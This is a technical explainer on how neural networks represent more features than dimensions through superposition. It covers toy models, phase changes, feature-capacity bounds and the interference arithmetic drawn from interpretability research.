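# Capacity limits and the emergence of specialised structure in neural networks

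## What are capacity, superposition and specialised subspaces?

A neural network processes its input as lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies a list by a matrix of trained weights and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The output is a new list, called the layer's activation vector, and the number of entries in it is the layer's width, m. Designers fix m before training, and it may not be large enough. A language model may have a width of a few thousand, but its training text contains far more people, places, idioms and points of grammar than that, any of which may help it predict the next word.

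A network with too few dimensions may fail to represent the less useful properties of its data. It may also store many properties along overlapping directions, which is called superposition, or reserve certain directions, called a specialised subspace, for one kind of work. Similar structure can arise in networks with more dimensions than they need, so finding it in a trained model does not show that a shortage of dimensions caused it.

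### Activation vectors and features

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer takes information from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, then adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads move information between positions. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers act on each position separately, using neurons that each compute one weighted sum and apply a nonlinear function to it.

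In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) expected the dimensions of the residual stream to be in very high demand. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, while a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, there are about a hundred neurons in earlier layers for every stream dimension they can use to pass information on. This ratio is only suggestive, because many of those neurons may write much the same thing to the stream, or nothing at all on a given input.

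A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog. The usual model gives each feature a direction in activation space. If the features have values f₁, f₂ and so on for a given input, and their directions are the vectors w₁, w₂ and so on, then the activation vector is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

with one term for each of the d features. This is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, support it with the well-known arithmetic of word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", and with an argument from convenience: a neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can pick out a property in a single step if that property lies along a direction. The hypothesis need not hold for every concept. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature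 Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, point to representations of days and months that lie on a circle in a plane, although they add that a circle may also come from several one-dimensional features squeezed together. A claim that certain named features are in superposition requires only those features to be linear.

Counting d requires deciding what counts as a feature, which is less settled than the formula suggests. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They use the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. This definition also depends on capacity, because it identifies features by what a larger network would do.

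### Superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, which means that the inner product of the two vectors is not zero. And a single readout, a map from the activation vector back to the feature values, must recover every feature in the set to a stated accuracy. The measure of accuracy is the share of a feature's variance that the readout explains,

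R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature),

so that 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The set passes if R² is at least 1 − ε for every feature, where ε is whatever tolerance one has chosen.

When feature directions overlap, reading one feature also picks up others. Suppose we read feature 1 by taking the inner product of h with w₁. The result is f₁ times the squared length of w₁, plus a term (w₁·wⱼ)fⱼ for every other active feature j whose direction is not perpendicular to w₁. These extra terms are called interference. They vanish on inputs where the overlapping features are inactive. This is why sparsity, the condition that each feature is inactive on most inputs, matters so much here.

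The smallest case has two features and a layer of one dimension. Each feature equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the two have opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂. A readout that treats positive values of h as feature 1 and negative values as feature 2 errs only when both features are active, because they then cancel and h is 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that R² for each feature is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear readout reaches only 0.5, however small p is. Under a strict tolerance, these features can therefore be recovered, and so count as being in superposition, only if the readout includes a nonlinear step. Probes are simple models, often linear, trained to predict a named property from activation vectors. A poor score from a linear probe therefore does not show that the property is missing.

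Features can overlap and still be recoverable even when there are no more features than dimensions. For example, two directions at 60 degrees in a plane overlap, but a linear map can separate them exactly. The case of interest is the one Elhage and colleagues define as superposition, in which there are more recoverable features than dimensions. Some features must then overlap, because m dimensions hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions.

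### Why a polysemantic neuron is not enough

Researchers became interested in superposition because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that fires both for images of cats and for images of cars. Such a neuron is polysemantic, but an example from Shi and colleagues shows why it should not be assumed to be a case of superposition.

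In a layer with two neurons and two features, each feature can lie along the axis of one neuron, so that w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes them roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first neuron's activation becomes 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and the second's becomes 0.71(f₁ + f₂), so both neurons now respond to both features. But the inner product of the two directions is still −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and adding and subtracting the two activations, then rescaling, recovers f₁ and f₂ exactly. There are as many dimensions as features, and the features do not interfere. If the same plane held five features, no rotation would make all five directions perpendicular.

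The neurons are only one set of axes among many. Elhage and colleagues call axes a privileged basis when a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, as it does on the neurons in an MLP layer. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. A mixed response from a single coordinate of the stream is therefore very weak evidence of anything.

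### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its application to neural networks. Sparse coding, which Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s in work on vision, describes each piece of data as a combination of a few elements from a large dictionary. Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics that took shape in the 2000s, established conditions for recovering a long vector with few nonzero entries from far fewer measurements than it has entries.

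Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied how word embeddings represent words with several meanings. Standard embeddings at the time gave each word one vector, so "tie" had a single vector for the garment, the drawn match and the physical act. Under a simplified model of how text is generated, they proved that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, with each sense weighted by its share of the word's occurrences. They then used sparse coding, with a dictionary of about 2000 atoms, to recover approximate senses from the embeddings. To test the weighted-sum prediction, they merged random pairs of words into artificial ambiguous words and retrained the embeddings. With GloVe, a common embedding method, the average cosine similarity between the actual vector and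 the predicted sum (1 would mean the same direction) was 0.91 for a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 for 30,000.

Meanings share a vector here because the method provides only one vector per spelling. Extra dimensions would not have given "tie" a second vector. The result is good evidence that meanings can share a vector and remain recoverable, but it provides little evidence about the effects of having too few dimensions.

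Interpretability researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. It holds that networks mix features because they have more features to represent than neurons. Elhage and colleagues then demonstrated the effect in small trained networks. Researchers have since returned to sparse coding to look for features in larger ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active directions in a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat those directions as candidate features.

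### What "capacity" can mean

Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that researchers call capacity. Asking which resource is running out clears up much of the confusion between them.

Width is the number of dimensions, and it limits how many feature directions can be perpendicular. The number of distinguishable states also depends on numerical precision. If each coordinate lies between −R and R, and two values count as different only when they are at least δ apart, a vector of width m has at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵐ distinguishable states. For example, ten coordinates between −1 and 1 with a resolution of 0.5 allow 5¹⁰ states, a little under ten million, however the feature directions are arranged. With unlimited precision, even one coordinate could in principle take infinitely many values, so finite width alone does not limit information.

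Parameters are the stored weights. A linear map that reads d features from a layer of width m needs d times m weights, so reading a million features from a thousand dimensions would require a billion weights for the readout alone. A network might have room for a feature in its activations and still lack the weights to compute or use it.

Recovering features also depends on k, the number active at once. Suppose three features, whose values are zero or positive, have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is active, a readout that discards negative values recovers it exactly. If all three are active with equal values, they cancel, and the activation vector is the same as when no feature is active. No readout can distinguish these two inputs, even with greater precision.

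A network can therefore be short of one resource without being short of another. A layer with a dimension for every feature may still be too imprecise to distinguish the features' values. A narrow layer may represent a very large number of features well if few of them occur together. If there is a limit on how many concepts a model can keep active at once, it could exist even in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions.

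The term feature capacity refers to something narrower, a measurement on the feature directions. For feature i it is

‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features including i itself. The value is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and ½ for each member of the opposite pair described earlier, so one can think of it as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity feature dimensionality. It describes geometry, and a feature with a low value may still be easy to recover.

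### Specialised subspaces

A specialised subspace is a restricted set of directions, or of sparse combinations of directions, that a network uses much more for one kind of computation than for others. Specialisation is therefore a matter of degree, and it is compatible with superposition because features can overlap heavily within a group of directions even if the group is separate from other directions.

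In the simplest case the subspace is linear, meaning it contains every weighted sum of a few directions, as a plane through the origin does in three-dimensional space. An attention head, for example, often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that two heads can avoid interacting by writing to separate subspaces of the residual stream. The head's design fixes the number of dimensions and training determines only which directions it uses, so a small subspace is not by itself a sign of specialisation.

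Directions can span a space even when their sparse combinations cover almost none of it. In three-dimensional space, for example, the points with at most one nonzero coordinate, which must be positive, form three rays along the axes. The directions of these rays span the whole space, but almost every point lies off the rays, as does the sum of any two nonzero points on different rays. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a set of this sort, called the J-space. Each of the directions used to build it corresponds to one token in the model's vocabulary, and together they may span the entire residual stream.

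The difference affects how experimenters do ablation, which means removing a component or direction from a network's activations and measuring what changes. They can ablate a linear subspace by projecting it out. But projecting out the full span of a set like the J-space might leave nothing of the activation vector, so the experimenter has to identify the few directions that are active on the given input and remove only those.

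### When a limit is the cause

Structure is capacity-driven if it would weaken or vanish when the capacity limit was lifted and everything else stayed the same. Observing a shortage and a structure in the same network does not establish this, because the claim is also about a second network without the limit, which usually nobody has trained. Bereska and Gavves list three explanations for polysemantic neurons: perpendicular features that do not line up with the neurons, redundancy that results from noise during training, and a shortage of neurons relative to important concepts. Only the shortage would make the polysemanticity capacity-driven. If the features were merely rotated, as in the two-neuron example, the network could have many spare neurons and still be just as polysemantic.

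Anyone who makes such a claim must also specify which limit they mean, because it is hard to change one limit while holding the data, the training objective and the other resources fixed. For instance, widening the residual stream enlarges every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, which increases the number of parameters. If a structure then disappeared, it might have depended on either the width or the number of parameters.

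Overlap between features can also have more than one cause. If a layer represents more than m features, some must overlap, but this does not explain why training kept the additional features or why particular ones ended up close together. Prieto and colleagues found the months of the year arranged in a circle in their models, and traced the circle to how the names of the months occur together in text. In such a model, the months may well share dimensions because width is limited, while their order comes from the data.

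## When does training make features share dimensions?

When a layer has m dimensions and more than m features, the network can make features share dimensions, or it can give the m most useful features a dimension each and drop the rest. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors on its data. Whether features share dimensions therefore depends on which option has the lower loss and whether training finds it.

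### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case from the previous section has two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a layer of one dimension. The network can use the dimension for feature 1 and drop feature 2. Or it can give the two features opposite directions, so that the layer's value is h = f₁ − f₂, and read them with a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It then estimates feature 1 as ReLU(h) and feature 2 as ReLU(−h).

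The shared arrangement produces an error only when both features are active and cancel. Both estimates are then 0 instead of 1, for a total squared error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p². If the network instead drops feature 2 and reads it as zero, the squared error is 1 whenever that feature is active, so the expected error is p. With p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.05 for dropping. Sharing has the lower error when 2p² is less than p, which means when p is below 1/2.

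This comparison slightly understates how well dropping a feature can work, because zero is not the best guess for a feature that the readout has no information about. Always guessing the feature's mean, p, reduces the expected error to the feature's variance, p(1 − p), and lowers the crossover to p = 1/3. Shi and colleagues warn that comparisons like these test one particular procedure against another, not the best version of each.

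When h is 0, the ideal estimate of each feature is the probability that both features are active given that h is 0, which is q = p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). If p is at most 1/2, the readout ReLU((1 − q)h + q) gives this estimate for feature 1, and still gives 1 when only feature 1 is active and 0 when only feature 2 is. With this readout, the crossover returns to 1/2. The exact crossover therefore depends on the details of the readout, but sharing has a large advantage at small p either way.

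| Arrangement | Expected total error | p = 0.05 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions, plain ReLU | 2p² | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| Opposite directions, adjusted ReLU | 2p²(1 − p)²/(p² + (1 − p)²) | 0.005 | 0.22 |
| One feature dropped, read as zero | p | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| One feature dropped, read as its mean | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.24 |
| Opposite directions, best linear readout | p(1 − p) | 0.0475 | 0.24 |

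The last row shows why sparsity alone is not enough. The squared correlation between h and either feature is 1/2 at every p, so a linear readout explains at most half the variance of each feature. The lowest total error is therefore the same as when one feature is read perfectly and the other not at all. Without a nonlinear step, sharing a dimension does not reduce the error here, however rare the features are.

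### A toy model with many features

Elhage and colleagues studied the same trade-off by training small networks on artificial data, where they knew the features in advance. In their data each of the d features is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W, whose columns are the feature directions, compresses these values into an activation vector h = Wf of width m. The readout multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) for each feature, and applies a ReLU:

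f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ).

Training chooses W and the biases to minimise the average over inputs of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for something that varies in real networks, namely how much the network's output would improve if it represented the feature accurately.

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was active on every input, the network gave each of the five most important features its own direction, perpendicular to the others. It gave the other fifteen directions of length zero and set each one's bias to the feature's average value, as in the improved version of dropping above. A network without the ReLU learned the same solution at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, as features became sparser, the less important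 ones began to share dimensions first, in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. At the highest sparsity, all the represented features shared dimensions. A larger network, with 80 features and 20 dimensions, behaved similarly.

A network with two dimensions stored more of its five features when each was active less often. When the features were dense, it represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was active on a fifth of inputs, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was active on a tenth of inputs, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

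The loss on inputs with a single active feature explains most of this. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the loss is

Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ·wⱼ + bⱼ)².

The first term is the error on the active feature, and the second adds up the false readings on all the others. With a linear readout, every nonzero inner product would add to the loss. The ReLU sets negative readings to zero, so negative inner products add nothing to it, which is why opposite directions work so well. If the biases are negative, the ReLU can also remove small positive readings, although a negative bias also lowers the reading of a feature that is active. The pentagon needs negative biases because each direction has a small positive overlap with its two neighbours, which are 72 degrees away.

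Sharing dimensions causes more error when several features are active, because interference from different features can add up and also affects the readings of the active features themselves. As p falls, these inputs become rarer relative to inputs with one active feature. The loss on single-feature inputs described above then makes up more of the total, and the penalty for packing in extra features shrinks.

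### Own dimension, shared dimension or none

In the experiments, the network gives a feature its own dimension, makes it share one, or drops it. To see where one outcome changes to another, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features in one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, while varying p from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They plotted the outcome for the second feature and called the plot a phase diagram, by analogy with the charts that show at which temperatures and pressures a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

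The on/off features from earlier give a rough version of this diagram by hand. If the second feature has importance I, sharing costs p²(1 + I), and dropping whichever feature matters less costs p times the smaller of I and 1. Sharing is cheaper when

p < min(I, 1)/(1 + I).

Two equally important features share a dimension when the probability p that each is active is below 1/2. If one is ten times as important as the other, they share one only below p = 1/11, or about 0.09. A collision, when both features are active at once, damages both readings, and the network gains little by risking an important feature to represent a minor one. Sharing is worthwhile for such a pair only when the features are sparse enough that collisions are rare.

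Elhage and colleagues made the equivalent calculation for their own data, comparing three settings of the weights: [1, 0], which keeps only the first feature; [0, 1], which keeps only the second; and [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions. The loss of each setting changes smoothly with p and importance, but the best setting changes abruptly where two of the loss curves cross. Physicists call this a first-order phase change, and the trained networks showed similarly sharp boundaries.

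When a layer has three features but only two dimensions, the extra feature can share a dimension with one of the others, or the other two can share one and leave it a dimension of its own. How a feature is stored therefore depends on the other features in the layer as well as on its own sparsity and importance. The same feature could have its own dimension in one network and share one in another that has to represent more important features.

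### How the dimensions divide up

The three outcomes don't specify how much of a dimension a sharing feature has. The feature capacity introduced earlier, Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², measures this. Each feature in an opposite pair has capacity 1/2. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each direction has inner product 1 with itself, 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The squares add up to 1 + 0.191 + 1.309 = 2.5, so each feature has capacity 2/5. The capacities add up to one dimension for the pair and two for the pentagon.

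Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, proved that the capacities in a layer can never add up to more than m. One way to see this uses the m × m matrix F = Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ. The denominator of Cᵢ is wᵢᵀFwᵢ. If the directions span the whole space, F has an inverse, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ).

Dividing by the denominator shows that Cᵢ is at most wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Over all features, these upper limits sum to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m because F⁻¹F is the m × m identity matrix. If the directions span fewer than m dimensions, the same argument within their span gives a smaller total.

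The total capacity can be less than m. The two directions from the previous section, which are 60 degrees apart, each have capacity 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8, for a total of 1.6 in a plane, where m = 2. Unused capacity means that the directions overlap more than they need to. It does not imply that the network has lost information, since a linear map can still separate these two features exactly.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use F to describe what happens when the total does reach m. The inequality above must then be an equality for every feature, which requires each feature's direction to be an eigenvector of F, meaning that multiplying it by F stretches it without turning it. For unit vectors, the capacity of a feature is 1 divided by its stretch factor. In their example, three features form a triangle in one plane and two more form an opposite pair along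 the perpendicular axis. The stretch factors are 3/2 for the triangle and 2 for the pair, so each feature has a capacity of 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair, and the capacities add up to the three dimensions available. Eigenvectors with different stretch factors are perpendicular, so unless all the features have the same stretch factor, features that fill the layer completely fall into groups that do not interfere with each other. Renumbering the features does not change F, which makes it useful when nobody knows in advance which features belong together. But the theorem assumes that the capacities add up to m and does not show that training will make them do so.

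Elhage and colleagues found signs that training often makes features share dimensions in toy models. They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the number of dimensions per represented feature as they varied the sparsity. This number stayed close to 1 and then close to 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity, rather than declining smoothly. It stayed near 1/2 because most features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. The capacities of individual features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, which are the values for a tetrahedron, a triangle, an opposite pair and a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues suspected that at least some of this geometry was specific to their model.

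### Equal marginal gains

Scherlis and colleagues ask how best to divide m available dimensions among features. They assume that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, and that suitable directions exist for every possible division. The best division then uses all m dimensions, and the remaining question is how much capacity, between 0 and 1, each feature should get.

A feature's marginal gain is the fall in loss from giving it slightly more capacity. If two features each have some capacity but less than a full dimension, and one has a higher marginal gain, moving a little capacity to it from the other would lower the loss. At the optimum, all the features that share dimensions must therefore have the same marginal gain. A feature with its own dimension can have a higher marginal gain, because it can't use more than one dimension, and a dropped feature can have a lower one,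 because it has no capacity left to move elsewhere.

Sharing also requires diminishing returns to a feature's capacity. If each additional unit of capacity helps more than the last, moving capacity from one feature to another makes the next move more worthwhile, until one feature has a full dimension or the other has none. The best arrangement would then have no sharing, even with many more features than dimensions.

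To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to solve exactly. It has to compute a sum of squares, Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. It has only m neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and its output is the total plus a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss works out as

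(K − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where K is the average of fᵢ⁴. For a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 this is the kurtosis, which is large when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

The first sum penalises giving a feature the wrong weight in the output. The second penalises products of two different features, which appear in the network's output whenever their directions overlap but are absent from the target. Raising K makes the first kind of error more expensive relative to the second, so it favours representing more features at the price of some overlap. After setting the length of wᵢ to its best value for a given capacity, the marginal gain of feature i is

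2 [(K − 1)vᵢ / ((K − 3)Cᵢ + 2)]².

If K is above 3, the denominator grows with Cᵢ, so returns to capacity diminish. If K is below 3, returns increase, and the best solution gives the m most important features a dimension each and drops the others. If K is exactly 3, the gain does not depend on capacity, so equally important features can share dimensions or not with the same loss.

Above the threshold, a single cutoff λ determines which features share dimensions. Features with importance of at least λ each have their own dimension. The optimum drops those with importance of at most 2λ/(K − 1), and features in between share dimensions, with capacities that rise linearly with importance. The capacities must add up to m, which fixes the value of λ.

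If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed over an interval centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which rises as the feature becomes sparser and exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. With p = 0.05, the kurtosis is 36, and features can share dimensions if their importances differ by a factor of up to 17.5. Suppose a layer has three dimensions and six such features, five of them with importance 1. According to the formulas, the sixth feature gets its own dimension once its importance reaches about 2.3, and is dropped once its importance falls to about 0.09.

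These numbers do not carry over directly to other models. On/off features, shifted and rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a kurtosis above 3 when p is below about 0.21, but the earlier calculation favoured sharing such features up to p = 1/2. The two tasks penalise different errors: overlap in the sum of squares produces unwanted products that no later step removes, while the toy model's ReLU filters out much of the interference from overlap.

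Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model and that of Elhage and colleagues with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (smoothed ReLU) activations. Their own model kept the same general pattern in each case, switching abruptly between dropping a feature and giving it a full dimension when features were dense, and changing gradually through sharing when they were sparse. Elhage and colleagues' model had a large region in which the capacity of the varied feature stayed close to 1/2, as one would expect from opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, it sometimes made a feature share even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other, which never happened in the sum-of-squares model. More important features therefore tend to get more capacity, but how important a feature must be to get a full dimension depends on the architecture and the task.

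### Thousands of features

In layers with thousands of features, each direction overlaps slightly with many others, so polygons and opposite pairs are a poor guide to them. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained versions of the toy model with up to 8192 features, all equally frequent and important. Unlike Elhage and colleagues, they gave the readout its own weights.

In these networks the interference on any one reading is a sum of many small terms, and its distribution approaches a normal distribution as the number of features grows. The combined size of the overlaps then matters far more than any individual overlap. The trained weights were correspondingly uniform. In a network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the weight from each feature to its own reading was about 1.29 and each bias was about −0.18, while the overlaps looked like noise around zero. Three numbers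 therefore describe the network well: the weight of a feature on its own reading, the bias, and the typical size of the interference.

Cowsik and colleagues derived a lower limit on that interference for a given width and constructed a set of weights that reaches it. With the other two numbers optimised, the constructed network had almost the same loss as trained ones. This is strong evidence that training can find the best arrangement among those that treat identical features alike, though an arrangement that treats them differently might do better.

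Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, found that trained networks treat identical features differently when the layer is narrow enough. They used the original model with its shared weights and 10,000 features of equal frequency and importance, with an average of 50 active at once. In narrow layers, some features had directions of similar, substantial length, while the rest had directions of almost no length, so the network had in effect dropped them. Wider layers represented more features with substantial length, until at a critical width they represented all of them this way. They call the regime below this width partial representation and the regime above it full representation.

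Superposition already occurs in layers narrower than the critical width. Even the narrowest layers tested represented more features than they had dimensions. The two-feature calculation explains why. A network with m perpendicular features in a layer can add one more by placing it opposite an existing feature. The benefit is proportional to p and the harm to p², so the benefit always outweighs the harm when features are sufficiently rare. At the critical width, it becomes worthwhile to represent all the features.

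A dropped feature costs the same at any width, because its error is just its variance. The cost of a represented feature falls as the layer widens and interference shrinks. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, active values were spread evenly between 0 and 2, and for small p dropping a feature costs about 4p/3. When all d features are represented and the layer is wide enough, each costs about

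(2/3) p² (d/m) ln(1/p).

Full representation becomes worthwhile when the second cost is no greater than the first. If k̄ = pd is the average number of active features, this puts the critical width at

m* ∼ k̄ ln(d/k̄),

up to a constant factor of order one. For 10,000 features with 50 active, k̄ ln(d/k̄) is about 265. With 100,000 features and still 50 active, it would be only about 380. The number of features that are active together therefore matters much more than the total number of features, at least when they are all alike. The trained networks followed this relation closely as the number of active features varied.

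Below the critical width, most of the loss comes from errors on dropped features, so it grows in proportion to k̄ and depends only weakly on width. Above the critical width, most of the loss comes from interference, and it grows roughly with the square of k̄ and falls as 1/m. Researchers have also reported this pattern in some open language models.

Real features are unlikely to be equally frequent, so Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with frequencies that follow a power law. Feature i is active with probability proportional to i raised to a negative exponent, while the average number of active features stays fixed. In narrow layers, frequent features were more likely to be represented than rare ones. A steeper power law raised the critical width, because the rarest features were the last to be worth representing, but it lowered the loss. Their simplest theory did not predict the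 lower loss, because it treats all represented features as equally crowded and, for wide layers, gives a loss that depends only on the average frequency. In the trained networks, frequent features were less crowded and so had less interference. A corrected calculation predicted the right direction of change in the loss for mildly unequal frequencies.

Elhage and colleagues had already seen the same thing on a small scale, with five features in a plane, each active on 5% of inputs. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four directions moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement switched from a pentagon to two opposite pairs that left out the rare feature. The theories in this section mostly assume that features are active independently of each other. Correlations can change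 the arrangement considerably, as Prieto and colleagues found, and can even make some interference helpful.

### What is optimal and what training finds

The work described here uses both calculations of the lowest possible loss and results from trained networks, sometimes in the same diagram. Neither can substitute for the other, because a trained network may not reach the lowest possible loss.

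Elhage and colleagues' calculated phase diagram shows the best of three weight settings that they chose in advance. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath worked out the exact expected loss for a version without biases and found another solution, which Shi and colleagues discuss. When both features are dense and important, the best weights can be close to 1/√2 for both, with the same sign. The output for each feature is then the average of the two features' values, which is a reasonable guess if both are usually active. None of the three settings resembles this solution, so the calculated diagram is less reliable where features are dense.

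Training can also miss a better solution. In the experiment with five features in a plane, gradient descent had difficulty moving from a pentagon to two pairs or back, and some networks ended with the worse arrangement. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained each model several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss. They also plotted the worse solutions to track the loss of each arrangement separately and confirm that the best arrangement switches where the two loss curves cross. For a variant with ten features and five ReLU neurons in the hidden layer, they trained 1000 networks at each setting and showed only the best.

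This selection is reasonable if the aim is to find the optimum, but it also makes the published arrangements tidier than a single run would produce. A large language model usually gets one training run. Even if sharing dimensions is the best solution for its features, the particular arrangement may depend partly on the initial weights, and training can leave features mixed together in neurons when there is room to separate them.

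Another reason for caution is that a feature's capacity can change suddenly during training. In a toy network whose features all ended in opposite pairs, individual features stayed at one capacity and then jumped to another, sometimes swapping places, rather than moving gradually towards 1/2. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. If training had stopped before one of these jumps, the network's capacity would have been divided differently from how it was at the end, even though the loss curve might have looked flat.

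Theory and training agree more closely for large systems. The artificial weights of Cowsik and colleagues match the trained loss, and the predictions of Guo and colleagues track both the number of represented features and the loss. However, Guo and colleagues' theory finds the best solution only among arrangements with one group of equally long directions and one group of zeros. In layers with full representation, the trained networks had a slightly lower loss than the theory predicted for this idealised arrangement. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to the networks' finite size and expect it to vanish for very large ones.

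Some results do not depend on training. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) take the feature directions as given and ask when the toy model's readout identifies exactly which on/off features are active. For random combinations of features and suitably spread directions, the readout succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features is up to the order of m/ln d. If it has to succeed for every combination, the number falls to the order of √m, even when the directions' overlaps are all equally small. These theorems show that good directions exist and how well a simple readout can use them, whether or not gradient descent would find them.

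## How many features can a layer hold, and how many can it compute with?

An m-dimensional layer has at most m directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it has room for far more that are nearly perpendicular. The number of nearly perpendicular directions is often quoted as the layer's capacity, but it is a poor guide to how many features the network can use, because small overlaps add up when many features are active and reading a stored feature is easier than computing a new one.

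### Nearly perpendicular directions

Random directions are enough to show how many fit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a standard construction in which every coordinate of a feature direction is either 1/√m or −1/√m, with the sign chosen by a coin flip. Each direction then has length 1, and the inner product of two directions is an average of m random signs. The chance that this average exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). Since d directions form d(d − 1)/2 pairs, the chance that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than d² exp(−mμ²/2). As long as this is no more than 1, some choice of signs keeps every overlap within μ. A layer therefore has room for at least

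d = exp(mμ²/4)

directions. With m = 4,096 and overlaps of up to 0.1, that is about 28,000. Doubling the width raises it to about 780 million, and doubling the tolerated overlap instead raises it to about 6 × 10¹⁷.

The Welch bound limits how small the overlaps can be. For d directions of length 1, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Dividing by the number of ordered pairs, d(d − 1), gives the smallest possible average, and the worst overlap cannot be below the average:

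max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1))).

For m = 4,096 and d = 65,536, the worst overlap is at least about 0.015. Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain that directions reach this bound only when every pair overlaps equally. Random signs give a larger worst overlap, and the argument above proves only that some choice of signs keeps it below about 0.104.

The Welch bound barely changes as the number of directions, d, grows, and it approaches 1/√m, which is 0.0156 here. For very large d it underestimates the worst overlap, because a theorem by Noga Alon, which Garg and colleagues use, implies that this overlap must keep growing slowly with the logarithm of d.

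### From overlap to error

Suppose 100 of the 65,536 features are active, each with value 1, and every overlap has size 0.015. Reading an inactive feature then picks up 100 unwanted terms. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the typical error is 0.015 × √100, or 0.15. If they all have the same sign, the error is 1.5, larger than the reading of 1 that an active feature would produce.

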